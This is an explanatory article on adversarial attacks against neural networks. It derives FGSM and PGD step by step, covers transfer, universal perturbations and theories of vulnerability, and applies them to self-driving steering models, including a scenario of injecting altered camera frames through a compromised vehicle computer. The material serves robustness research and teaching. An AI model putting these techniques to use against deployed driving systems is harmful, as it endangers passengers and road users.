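# Gradient-based adversarial attacks on neural networks: FGSM, PGD with random restarts, and their use against driving models

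## Small input changes, large errors: the background

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model's output wrong. In the standard case, a faint pattern added to a photograph's pixels makes a neural network mislabel it, for example as an ostrich, even though the photograph looks the same to a person. Gradient-based attacks find such patterns with calculus instead of trial and error. They compute how the network's error changes with each pixel value, then move the pixels in the direction that increases the error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does it in many small ones. Researchers developed both methods on image classifiers and later tried them on networks that steer cars, where the output is a number instead of a label, so "wrong" needs a new definition.

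### Where the idea came from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a picture x, chose a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r that label, with every pixel value still between 0 and 1. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, they used a general-purpose optimisation routine (L-BFGS) to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's error relative to the wrong label. This approach worked on every sample they tried, in every network. For AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, the average distortion over 64 pictures was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

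Random noise does much less harm than changes computed to fool a network. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, enough to make the digits hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Distortions of about 0.06, computed to fool the network, reduced its accuracy to zero. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size, and ordinary testing on noisy images will almost never find the harmful directions.

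Computer security researchers had separately developed a similar attack. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, first presented at a conference in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) studied classifiers that use a score to separate malicious files from harmless ones. Their attack lowers this score by gradient descent. Whenever a step ends more than a fixed distance d_max from the original file, the algorithm moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region. PGD has the same basic structure. In their main experiment, the files were PDFs and the attacker could only add keywords, because removing content might break the file. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear classifier.

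Neural networks resisted the attack much better in that experiment because their score was almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a second term that made the file more like known harmless ones, the search could continue and many more files evaded detection. This is an early case of what is now called gradient masking, where following a model's gradients fails to find harmful changes that still exist.

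### One loss, two gradients

A network learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) write the loss as J(θ, x, y), where θ is the network's weights, x is the input and y is the correct answer. For a classifier, the loss is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. For a steering network, the loss is usually the squared difference between the predicted angle and the one the human driver chose.

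Training holds the pictures fixed and changes the weights. It computes ∇θJ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and takes a small step against it:

θ ← θ − (step size) · ∇θJ(θ, x, y)

An attack holds the weights fixed and changes the picture. It computes ∇xJ, the gradient with respect to the input, and goes the other way:

x ← x + (step size) · (a direction taken from ∇xJ(θ, x, y))

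Backpropagation, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, can also compute the gradient with respect to the input, ∇xJ, with little extra computation. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers, and ∇xJ has one entry for each, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. An attacker with access to the weights can therefore estimate how a small change to any of these numbers would affect the loss, using one forward and one backward pass.

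### How large a change counts as small

The change to the input is called the perturbation and is usually written δ. Its size is most often measured with one of two norms. The L∞ norm is the largest entry of δ in absolute value, max|δᵢ|, and the L2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of all δᵢ². The attacker's budget, ε, is the largest size allowed. Most work on FGSM and PGD applies this limit to the L∞ norm, so no pixel value may change by more than ε, though all of them may change by that much at once.

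The two norms can rank the same changes in opposite order. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing each of the 49,152 values by 0.031 gives an L∞ norm of 0.031 and an L2 norm of about 7, while changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 for both norms. Readers therefore need to know the norm to interpret an ε.

A perturbation budget, ε, is meaningless without the pixel scale. Image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8 steps becomes 8/255, or about 0.031, when software rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. Some steering code rescales them to run from −1 to 1, which makes the same 8 steps about 0.063. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007 in their best-known picture, which corresponded to the smallest brightness step of an 8-bit image after their network's conversion, whereas that step is 0.0039 on a scale from 0 to 1.

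Attack papers often call their perturbations imperceptible and use a small ε as a proxy because a computer can check it, but ε only loosely tracks what people notice. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed an ε of 0.25 on MNIST, a quarter of the whole range, and people could still read the digits easily because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink. The same ε would be plainly visible on a photograph of a road. Conversely, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes some values enormously along every sharp edge, yet nobody would notice. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) kept the L2 norm of their perturbations low and got road images that look much like the originals, only darker. A norm measures only how much the pixel values change, and few studies test whether a passenger or a monitoring program would notice the change.

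### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. This sounds far-fetched for cars. In the scenario Chernikova and colleagues describe, the attacker has gained control of one of the small computers inside the vehicle. The car's internal network does not check who sends a message, so that computer can pass off altered images as the camera's own. The attacker still needs a copy of the steering model. White-box results are best read as a measure of the worst that could happen for a given limit on how much the input can change, and designers mostly use them that way.

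A transfer attack doesn't require the target's gradients. The attacker trains or obtains a substitute model, computes the perturbation on it, and applies that perturbation to the target. Many papers call this a black-box attack, a broader term that also covers attacks that only query the target and observe its outputs. In the PDF experiment of Biggio and colleagues, attacks computed on a substitute trained on 100 files worked almost as well as attacks with full knowledge of the target.

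Transfer between neural networks is less consistent. Szegedy and colleagues computed perturbations that fooled one digit classifier every time. The same images caused an error rate of 26.2% in a network of a different shape trained on the same data, and 5.9% in a network of the same shape trained on different data. Noise of equal size caused error rates between 2% and 3%. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rates in the two networks rose to 98% and 43%, while the rates for noise barely changed. The transfer rate therefore depends heavily on the size of the perturbation and on how closely the network used to compute it resembles the target.

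Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "turn left". *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field, calls these error-generic and error-specific evasion.

Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) introduced a single fixed pattern that makes a classifier mislabel most natural images, and reported that such patterns also work well on other networks. This difference matters for driving because a car's camera delivers tens of frames each second, while the optimisation attack of Chernikova and colleagues took about 5 seconds per image on one model and 25 on another. An attacker can instead compute a universal perturbation in advance and add it to every frame.

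### From a camera frame to a steering angle

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) built DAVE-2, the reference point for steering networks, at the chip maker NVIDIA and described it in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. The network takes one frame from a front-facing camera and outputs one number, the steering command. The first layer normalises the pixel values. Five convolutional layers then slide small filters across the image to pick out features such as road edges, and three fully connected layers turn those features into the command. The network has about 250,000 weights. It was trained on data from about 72 hours of human driving to minimise the mean squared difference between its command and the driver's.

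Human drivers seldom leave the lane, so a network trained only on their driving never learns how to get back into it and slowly drifts off the road. To correct this, Bojarski and colleagues added shifted and rotated images to the training data, each paired with a command that would bring the car back within two seconds. A network trained this way may also correct on later frames an error that an adversarial perturbation caused on an earlier one.

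The other model that attack studies regularly target is Epoch, an entry in a public contest run by Udacity, an online education company. Its creator describes it in Towards Data Science's *CNN Model Comparison in Udacity’s Driving Simulator* as a model with nearly 34 million weights, similar to VGG, a family of large image classifiers.

Researchers who attack "Epoch" or "the NVIDIA model" (DAVE-2) have usually rebuilt the network themselves. The copies differ, so two papers' results for DAVE-2 may concern very different networks. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, list 6.3 million weights for their version, while Chernikova and colleagues list 467 million. Chernikova's layer table mentions none of the strides by which the original's first three layers skip positions and shrink the image. Without strides, a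 128 by 128 frame leaves 802,816 numbers for a fully connected layer of 582 neurons, so that layer alone would have 467 million weights, which matches the listed total.

Both studies used the recordings from Udacity's second challenge. According to *Deep Steering* (2017), Udacity launched its self-driving project in 2016, and this challenge involved predicting steering-wheel angles from video. *End-to-end Multi-Modal Multi-Task Vehicle Control for Self-Driving Cars with Visual Perception* (2018) lists six clips lasting around 20 minutes in all. Most papers report between 33,600 and 33,810 training frames. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction* (2022) reports 101,397, almost exactly three times as many, presumably because it counts the left and right cameras as well as the centre one. The test set has 5,614 frames, which is less than five minutes of driving at the recording rate of about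 20 frames per second. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a success rate over the whole test set is based on far fewer than 5,614 distinct scenes.

Chernikova and colleagues crop each 640 by 480 frame to 640 by 280, shrink it to 128 by 128 and pass it to the network. The resulting models are only moderately accurate. Deng and colleagues measured root-mean-square errors of 0.096 for Epoch and 0.106 for DAVE-2, compared with 0.207 for a model that always predicts "straight ahead".

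It is unclear what one unit on that scale means, because sources describe it differently. DAVE-2 outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, with zero for a straight road and negative values for left turns. For the Udacity recordings, Deng and colleagues describe angles in degrees rescaled to between −1 and 1. Chernikova and colleagues give a scaling factor of 1/25, which makes one unit 25 degrees, but their scaled angles run from −2.05 to 1.9. Towards Data Science attributes the factor of 1/25 and a limit of 25 degrees to Udacity's driving simulator, a different source of data. *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* (2019) plots the road recordings as steering-wheel angles in radians.

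One study uses a deviation of 0.3 as its threshold for a successful attack. On the first reading, that is 7.5 degrees. If the values are in radians, it is 17 degrees at the steering wheel, and the front wheels turn by only a small fraction of that. The extreme values seem to fit radians better, since −2.05 would then be 117 degrees at the steering wheel, an ordinary turn at a junction. The units are uncertain enough that any figure in degrees from these studies deserves suspicion.

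### Recorded images and moving cars

The simplest way to test a steering model is to run it on recorded frames and compare its steering commands with the driver's. In open-loop testing like this, the model's commands don't affect the next frame. In closed-loop testing, each command moves the car and so changes the next frame. Bojarski and colleagues did this with a simulator that redrew each recorded frame as it would look from the car's new position. Once the car was more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator put it back and counted one human intervention.

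Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, compared offline (open-loop) and online (closed-loop) testing on three models from the Udacity challenge, in more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, with no attacker involved. Open-loop tests missed many of the safety violations that closed-loop tests exposed, because small errors add up when the car acts on them. Large open-loop errors, however, always went with severe violations. The team looked for conditions under which open-loop tests could replace closed-loop ones, but found none where the two agreed with a probability above 71%.

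An adversarial perturbation that shifts the steering only slightly on each recorded frame could still send a car off the road if it pushes the same way for several seconds. A large deviation on a single frame is harder to judge, because Ul Haq and colleagues averaged prediction errors over whole image sequences, and a car that gets one bad command among many good ones may barely leave its path.

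## The fast gradient sign method: one step

An attacker who computes the gradient of the loss only once must use it to decide how to change every pixel. The fast gradient sign method is the best choice if the loss is linear over the whole perturbation budget. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014 alongside a theory of why adversarial examples exist, which has held up less well than the method.

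### Deriving the step

Write g for the input gradient ∇xJ(θ, x, y), measured at the clean image x. For a small perturbation δ, the loss at the changed image is roughly

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g·δ

where g·δ stands for the sum g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ over all n pixel values. The first term doesn't depend on δ, so the attacker wants to make g·δ as large as possible while keeping every entry of δ between −ε and ε.

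Because the limit applies to each entry separately, the attacker can choose each one without regard to the others. The term gᵢδᵢ can't exceed ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Doing this for every pixel gives

δ = ε · sign(g)

where sign is +1 for positive entries, −1 for negative ones and 0 for zeros. The predicted gain in the loss is ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

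For an image of three pixels with loss gradient g = (2, −1, 3) and an L∞ budget of 0.1, the step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the predicted increase in loss is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The second pixel has a third of the influence of the last one but moves just as far, because an L∞ budget limits each pixel separately.

The formula needs the correct label y. An attacker who doesn't have it can use the network's own prediction instead. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) lists this variant among its one-step methods.

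For a linear classifier with two classes, the step is exactly the worst possible change. Logistic regression computes one weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x + b, and turns it into a probability. For a given label, the loss moves in one direction as that sum grows, so the gradient has the same signs at every input, and no change within the budget raises the loss more than ε·sign(g). Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean digits, and 99% after one step with ε = 0.25.

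### Other norms and a chosen target

If the budget limits the L2 norm of δ instead of the L∞ norm, the entries compete for a shared allowance. The best perturbation then points exactly along the gradient:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

and the predicted gain is ε‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the length of g. Influential pixels now move further than weak ones. A third version divides the gradient by its largest entry, which respects the L∞ budget but leaves most of it unused. The three rules give quite different steps for the three-pixel image:

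| Rule (ε = 0.1, g = (2, −1, 3)) | Perturbation | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient | (0.100, −0.100, 0.100) | 0.60 |
| Gradient divided by its largest entry | (0.067, −0.033, 0.100) | 0.47 |
| Gradient divided by its length | (0.053, −0.027, 0.080) | 0.37 |

The last row looks weakest only because an L2 budget of 0.1 is tighter than an L∞ budget of 0.1. The sign step has a length of 0.17, and an L2 step of that length would have a predicted gain of 0.65. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), also describes a version that adds the raw gradient without rescaling. This version doesn't limit the change to any single pixel and can produce larger local changes.

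In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the correct label with the desired wrong one and moves downhill:

δ = −ε · sign(∇xJ(θ, x, y_target))

A targeted step lowers the loss for the target label, which makes the network more likely to predict it. Kurakin and colleagues often targeted the label to which the network gave the lowest probability for the clean image, so that a successful attack would make the network mistake a dog for something very different, such as an aeroplane, rather than for a similar breed.

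### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose all n pixel values have the same influence, so that every |gᵢ| equals m. The sign step then gains εmn, since all n contributions have the same sign. If the attacker instead picks each sign by coin toss, the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum has mean zero and standard deviation εm√n. The sign step therefore has √n times the effect of a typical random one.

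For a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, n is 49,152 and √n is about 222. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.01, the aligned step raises the loss by 4.9, while random signs typically change it by 0.02 and lower it about half the time. Both perturbations change every pixel value by the same amount, so they would look about equally faint to a person.

The entries of a real gradient g differ in size, and the advantage is the sum of their absolute values divided by the Euclidean length of g. This ratio ranges from 1, when one pixel has all the influence, to √n, when all n pixels have equal influence. For g = (2, −1, 3) it is about 1.6, close to the maximum of about 1.7 for three pixels.

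This arithmetic explains why the noise that Szegedy and colleagues added to digits did so little harm. It also suggests that training on noisy images gives almost no protection. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel value, and another with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. The sign method still caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, respectively, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the random-sign experiment on a far larger classifier and found no benefit.

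### What one step did to classifiers in 2014 and 2016

Goodfellow and colleagues ran most of their tests on MNIST with ε = 0.25. One step caused a softmax classifier, a linear model with one score per digit, to misclassify 99.9% of the test images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, misclassified only about 1% of clean digits but 89.4% of the adversarial examples, the latter with an average confidence of 97.6%. With confidence this high, discarding predictions the network is unsure about would not work as a safeguard.

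The team then attacked a convolutional maxout network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With ε = 0.1, the error rate was 87.15%, and the network gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Preprocessing had given the image values a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this ε isn't a tenth of the brightness range.

Combining networks barely helped against the attack. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, each trained from a different random start, had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack used the gradient of the whole ensemble and 87.9% when it used the gradient of only one member.

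Two years later, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran the first large test on photographs. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, they attacked Inception v3, a leading classifier of the time, on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. One step with ε = 2, on the scale from 0 to 255, halved the share of images for which the network's first choice was correct. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues reported that one step produced an error rate of 63% to 69% on ImageNet for every ε from 2 to 32, while many small steps towards the least likely label produced more than 99%.

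One-step perturbations also still caused errors after the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and attacked images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and classified the cropped photographs. With ε = 16 and 102 randomly chosen images, the network classified 79.8% of the clean photographs correctly and 36.4% of the attacked ones. With ε = 2 the gap was much smaller, with 65.7% of the clean photographs and 54.5% of the attacked ones classified correctly. The team did not try to adapt the perturbations to printing or to the lens.

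These figures come from digit classifiers of 2014 and a photograph classifier of 2015, all trained without defences, so they don't indicate the error rates of current models. They do show that a single gradient computation is often enough to make an undefended network misclassify its input.

### Are networks too linear?

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples come from the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. On that view, small pockets of error are scattered through the space of images like the rational numbers on the number line, so every image has one nearby, but a random test almost never hits one.

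Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks because they are too linear, rather than too nonlinear. Designers prefer parts that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. The common ReLU unit, for instance, passes on positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from such parts may share the weakness of a linear model, in which many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the output. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls this the linearity hypothesis.

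The success of FGSM was part of the evidence that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved one digit image steadily along the sign direction and plotted the network's ten scores. The scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets of input space, since the wrong label would then persist only over a narrow range.

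The hypothesis may also explain transfer. If differently built networks all resemble a linear classifier fitted to the same data, the same perturbations should fool them and even produce the same wrong labels. When a softmax classifier and the maxout network both misread an attacked digit, the softmax classifier chose the maxout network's wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point, did so 54.3% of the time. The RBF network was also much less confident in its errors. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and the team failed to train deeper versions that both resisted the attack and fitted the data.

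None of this proves that linearity is the cause. FGSM needs the loss to rise in the direction the gradient predicts, and a curved loss can do that too. Attacks based on a disputed theory can still work well, and *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) notes that researchers kept building attacks and defences on the linearity hypothesis despite its critics.

### Boundaries that run too close to the data

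Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the dimension argument. A perturbation changes a linear model's score by an amount that grows with n, but the score itself also grows with n, so the ratio stays the same. They enlarged the images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the digits misclassified, the attack needed a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both are a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the classifier with fifty times as many pixels was almost no more vulnerable.

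This is a good objection to the claim that high dimension alone makes a model fragile. It is weaker for images with more real detail, because enlarging a digit by interpolation adds pixels but hardly any new information. The comparison with noise still holds, because the aligned step and the random step act on the same score.

Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image was 100 by 100 pixels. The left half was random noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the classifier's decision boundary, and a person would see that change. Linear behaviour in 10,000 dimensions is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

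In their own explanation, photographs and digits occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. Ordinary training teaches a classifier to separate the classes on that sheet, but doesn't control the angle between its boundary and the sheet. The boundary can tilt until it is almost parallel to the sheet and very close to every image, while still classifying nearly all of them correctly. In one calculation, the data vary a million times less in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary along the low-variance direction from 10% to 90% of a right angle then changes the label of only 0.2% of the points. After the tilt, a small change that moves an image off the sheet crosses the boundary, although random noise rarely points in that direction.

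The tilt appeared in practice when the classifier overfitted. With strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, the classifier of 3s and 7s stayed close to the direction from the average 3 to the average 7. With weak regularisation it turned almost perpendicular to that direction, and the perturbations that fooled it looked like the fine noise that fools deep networks. Tanay and Griffin proved their results only for linear classifiers and hypothesised that they extend to deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt.

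### Patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that the mean of y·f(x) is clearly positive. It is robust if that mean stays positive even after an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation δ for each image. Useful but non-robust features help a classifier on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse them with a faint perturbation.

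They showed that such features exist by building a training set from CIFAR-10. For each image they chose a new class at random, computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class, and stored the perturbed image under the new label. To a person nearly every label looks wrong, since a picture of a dog may be labelled "ship". Yet a new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images, compared with 10% for chance and 95.3% for training on the original data. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help to identify the classes in ordinary images.

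Some of that accuracy might come from a leak, because the perturbation can also slightly strengthen visible features of the new class. To rule this out, the team ran a second version of the experiment in which they assigned the new classes by a fixed rule, so that everything visible in the pictures consistently pointed to a wrong class. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy.

This account explains transfer better than its rivals. Networks trained on similar data learn the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns in one network also reverses them in another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the relabelled images, and the kinds that learned most from the images were also fooled most often by transferred attacks. The researchers don't claim to have found the only cause, and they cite another researcher's adversarial examples that don't use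 such patterns.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how meaningful these patterns are. They trained networks on images containing only non-robust features, using four methods, three of which need no labels. In the worst case, the networks reached 31% of the accuracy that the same method achieved with the original CIFAR-10 images, compared with 79% for robust features. Non-robust features may therefore be shortcuts that help mainly when a network learns from labels.

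The three explanations partly concern different things, and more than one can be true. Linearity explains how small changes add up, tilting explains why the boundary is so close to an image, and non-robust features explain what the harmful directions contain. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that the main cause may be superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and changing robustness changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they tested only the second effect. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary,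 and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

### One gradient for the whole budget

FGSM measures the gradient at the clean image and uses it for the full step. In the three-pixel example, suppose the last pixel's influence is 3 at the start but falls steadily as the pixel moves, reaching zero at 0.05 and −3 at 0.1. Its contribution to the loss is then 3δ₃ − 30δ₃². The full step of 0.1 gains nothing from this pixel, so the total gain is 0.3 instead of the predicted 0.6. Stopping this pixel halfway would have made the total gain 0.375, but FGSM can't do that because it moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by exactly ε.

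The ImageNet results show signs of the same problem. The predicted gain grows sixteenfold between ε = 2 and ε = 32, but the error rate stays between 63% and 69%. When Kurakin and colleagues used the targeted version, an ordinarily trained Inception v3 classified 27.2% of the attacked images correctly at ε = 8 and 29.5% at ε = 16. A budget of 16 allows every perturbation that a budget of 8 does, so a perfect attack would never do worse with the larger budget.

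FGSM assumes that the gradient stays constant along its step. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) examined this assumption in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and their algorithm finds every point where a straight line between two images crosses from one linear piece to the next. On several networks, they found more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones, so the gradient changes more in the direction the attack uses. After a network is trained on one-step adversarial examples, a step along the clean image's gradient can even lower the loss instead of raising it, according to *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017).

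Any error FGSM finds is real, whatever the shape of the loss, but failing to find one is weak evidence of safety. There are 2ⁿ ways to move each of n pixel values up or down by ε, and FGSM tries only one of them and no smaller changes.

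## Many small steps: from the iterative method to PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes a new gradient after each small step, so unlike FGSM it can change direction where the loss stops rising. Every step needs a forward and a backward pass, so a 100-step attack takes about a hundred times as much computation as FGSM.

### The algorithm line by line

Let xᵗ be the image after t steps (t is a counter, not a power), and let x⁰ be the clean image x. The attacker chooses a step size α, smaller than the budget ε, and a number of steps T. The attack then repeats four operations T times:

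1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image: g = ∇xJ(θ, xᵗ, y).
2. Move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss: u = xᵗ + α · sign(g).
3. Project the result onto the budget, so that no pixel value is more than ε from its clean value: v = min(x + ε, max(x − ε, u)).
4. Clip to the values an image can hold: xᵗ⁺¹ = min(1, max(0, v)).

Projection means moving a point that has left a permitted region to the nearest point inside it. Under an L∞ budget the region is a box, so projection clips each pixel separately. If a clean pixel has a brightness of 250 out of 255 and the budget is 8, operation 3 keeps the perturbed value between 242 and 258, and operation 4 lowers the upper limit to 255. The order of these two operations doesn't matter, because the clean value lies inside both ranges.

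Under an L2 budget, the step is α · g/‖g‖₂, and projection scales the perturbation down to length ε whenever it is longer than that. A targeted attack computes the loss with the target label and subtracts the step, as in FGSM.

Recomputing the gradient at each step fixes the failure in the three-pixel example, where FGSM increased the loss by only 0.3 because moving the last pixel beyond 0.05 lowers the loss again. With α = 0.025, that pixel reaches 0.05 after two steps. Its gradient is then zero, so it stays there while the other two pixels continue to 0.1. The loss increases by 0.375 in total, the most possible within the perturbation budget.

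### Two names for nearly the same attack

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the iterative attack in 2016 as the "basic iterative method" (BIM). It starts at the clean image and combines projection and clipping in one formula, on the scale from 0 to 255:

min{255, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, u}}

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" set the step size α to 1, so pixel values stay whole numbers if ε is a whole number. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. That is enough for a pixel to change by the full ε with a few steps to spare, and it kept the amount of computation manageable.

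Against Inception v3, the iterative method produced more effective adversarial images than FGSM for budgets below 48, but it stopped improving at larger budgets. FGSM pushed accuracy almost to zero at ε = 128, but its perturbation at that size makes the picture unrecognisable to people, so we learn little about adversarial examples from its success at such budgets. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the iterative method is also called I-FGSM, and researchers have used it against networks that label every region of an image.

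In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues treated the attack as an optimisation problem in which the goal is to find the δ within the perturbation budget that maximises J(θ, x + δ, y). FGSM is a one-step attempt at this problem. The iterative method is essentially projected gradient descent, a standard technique for optimising a function under constraints.

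The iterative method and PGD use the same update rule, but PGD adds a random start. Mądry and colleagues began each run at a random point inside the box instead of at the clean image. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) describes the two attacks as identical apart from that initial random perturbation.

Researchers often use "PGD" more loosely than this definition. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* treats BIM and the L∞ version of PGD as equivalent. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents widely used attack software, lists them separately and associates PGD with repeated starts. Other researchers use "PGD" for runs that begin at the clean image. Readers therefore can't tell from the name alone where the search started, although the starting point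 can change the result.

PGD is called "descent" although the attack climbs the loss J, because climbing J is the same as descending on −J. The L∞ attack also uses a different step from textbook gradient descent, moving by α · sign(g) instead of α · g.

### One pixel and one peak

A single-pixel example illustrates the effect of the step size. Suppose that changing the pixel by δ changes the loss by 6δ − δ², and that the budget is 8. The gradient is 6 − 2δ, which is positive until δ = 3, where the loss has risen by 9, and negative after that.

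The gradient at the clean value is 6, so FGSM jumps to δ = 8. There the loss has changed by 48 − 64 = −16, so the attack has made the network's output better than it was on the clean image. PGD with α = 2 moves first to δ = 2, where the loss has risen by 8 and the gradient is still positive. The next step takes it to δ = 4, where the loss is again 8 above its clean value but the gradient is negative. PGD then keeps alternating between 2 and 4, on either side of the peak, without reaching it.

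Other step sizes fail in different ways:

| Step size α | Values of δ visited | Largest rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8, 0, 8, 0, … | 0 |
| 5 | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | 5 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 2, 4, … | 8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2, 2.4, 3.2, … | 8.96 |
| 0.1, ten steps only | 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0 | 5 |

An attack can miss the peak because its steps are so large that they jump over it, or because they are so small that it runs out of steps first. More steps help only in the second case. With α = 5, a thousand steps achieve no more than one. They can even do worse if the program returns the last point visited instead of the best one, because an even number of steps ends at zero.

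The step size α and step count T therefore have to be chosen together. A pixel needs at least ε/α steps to reach its limit, and more if any step moves it back. Some researchers set α to ε/T, which keeps the perturbation inside the box without projection, but then a pixel reaches its limit only if its gradient has the same sign at every step.

### Stopping when the search goes round in circles

This swinging also happens on real images, usually with many pixels at their limits. If we add a second pixel to the example, so that the change in the loss becomes 6δ₁ − δ₁² + 10δ₂, the attack with α = 2 visits (2, 2), (4, 4), (2, 6) and (4, 8), then alternates between (2, 8) and (4, 8). Projection holds the second pixel at its limit of 8 while the first one swings.

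Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, used such cycles to save computation. In fixed-step PGD, the next point depends only on the current one, so once the search returns to a perturbation it has already visited, it repeats the same loop forever.

After each step, their version stops if the network gives a wrong label, which counts as a success, or if the perturbation matches an earlier one, which counts as a failure. To save memory, the program stores a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation instead of the perturbation itself.

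All the cycles that Doldo and colleagues observed lay on the surface of the box, and many alternated between two points. Cycles of four or more points were much more common on the small CIFAR images than on ImageNet. Some cycles took hundreds of steps to appear. On one CIFAR-10 model, a two-point cycle began after 845 steps in one run and a four-point cycle began after 934 in another.

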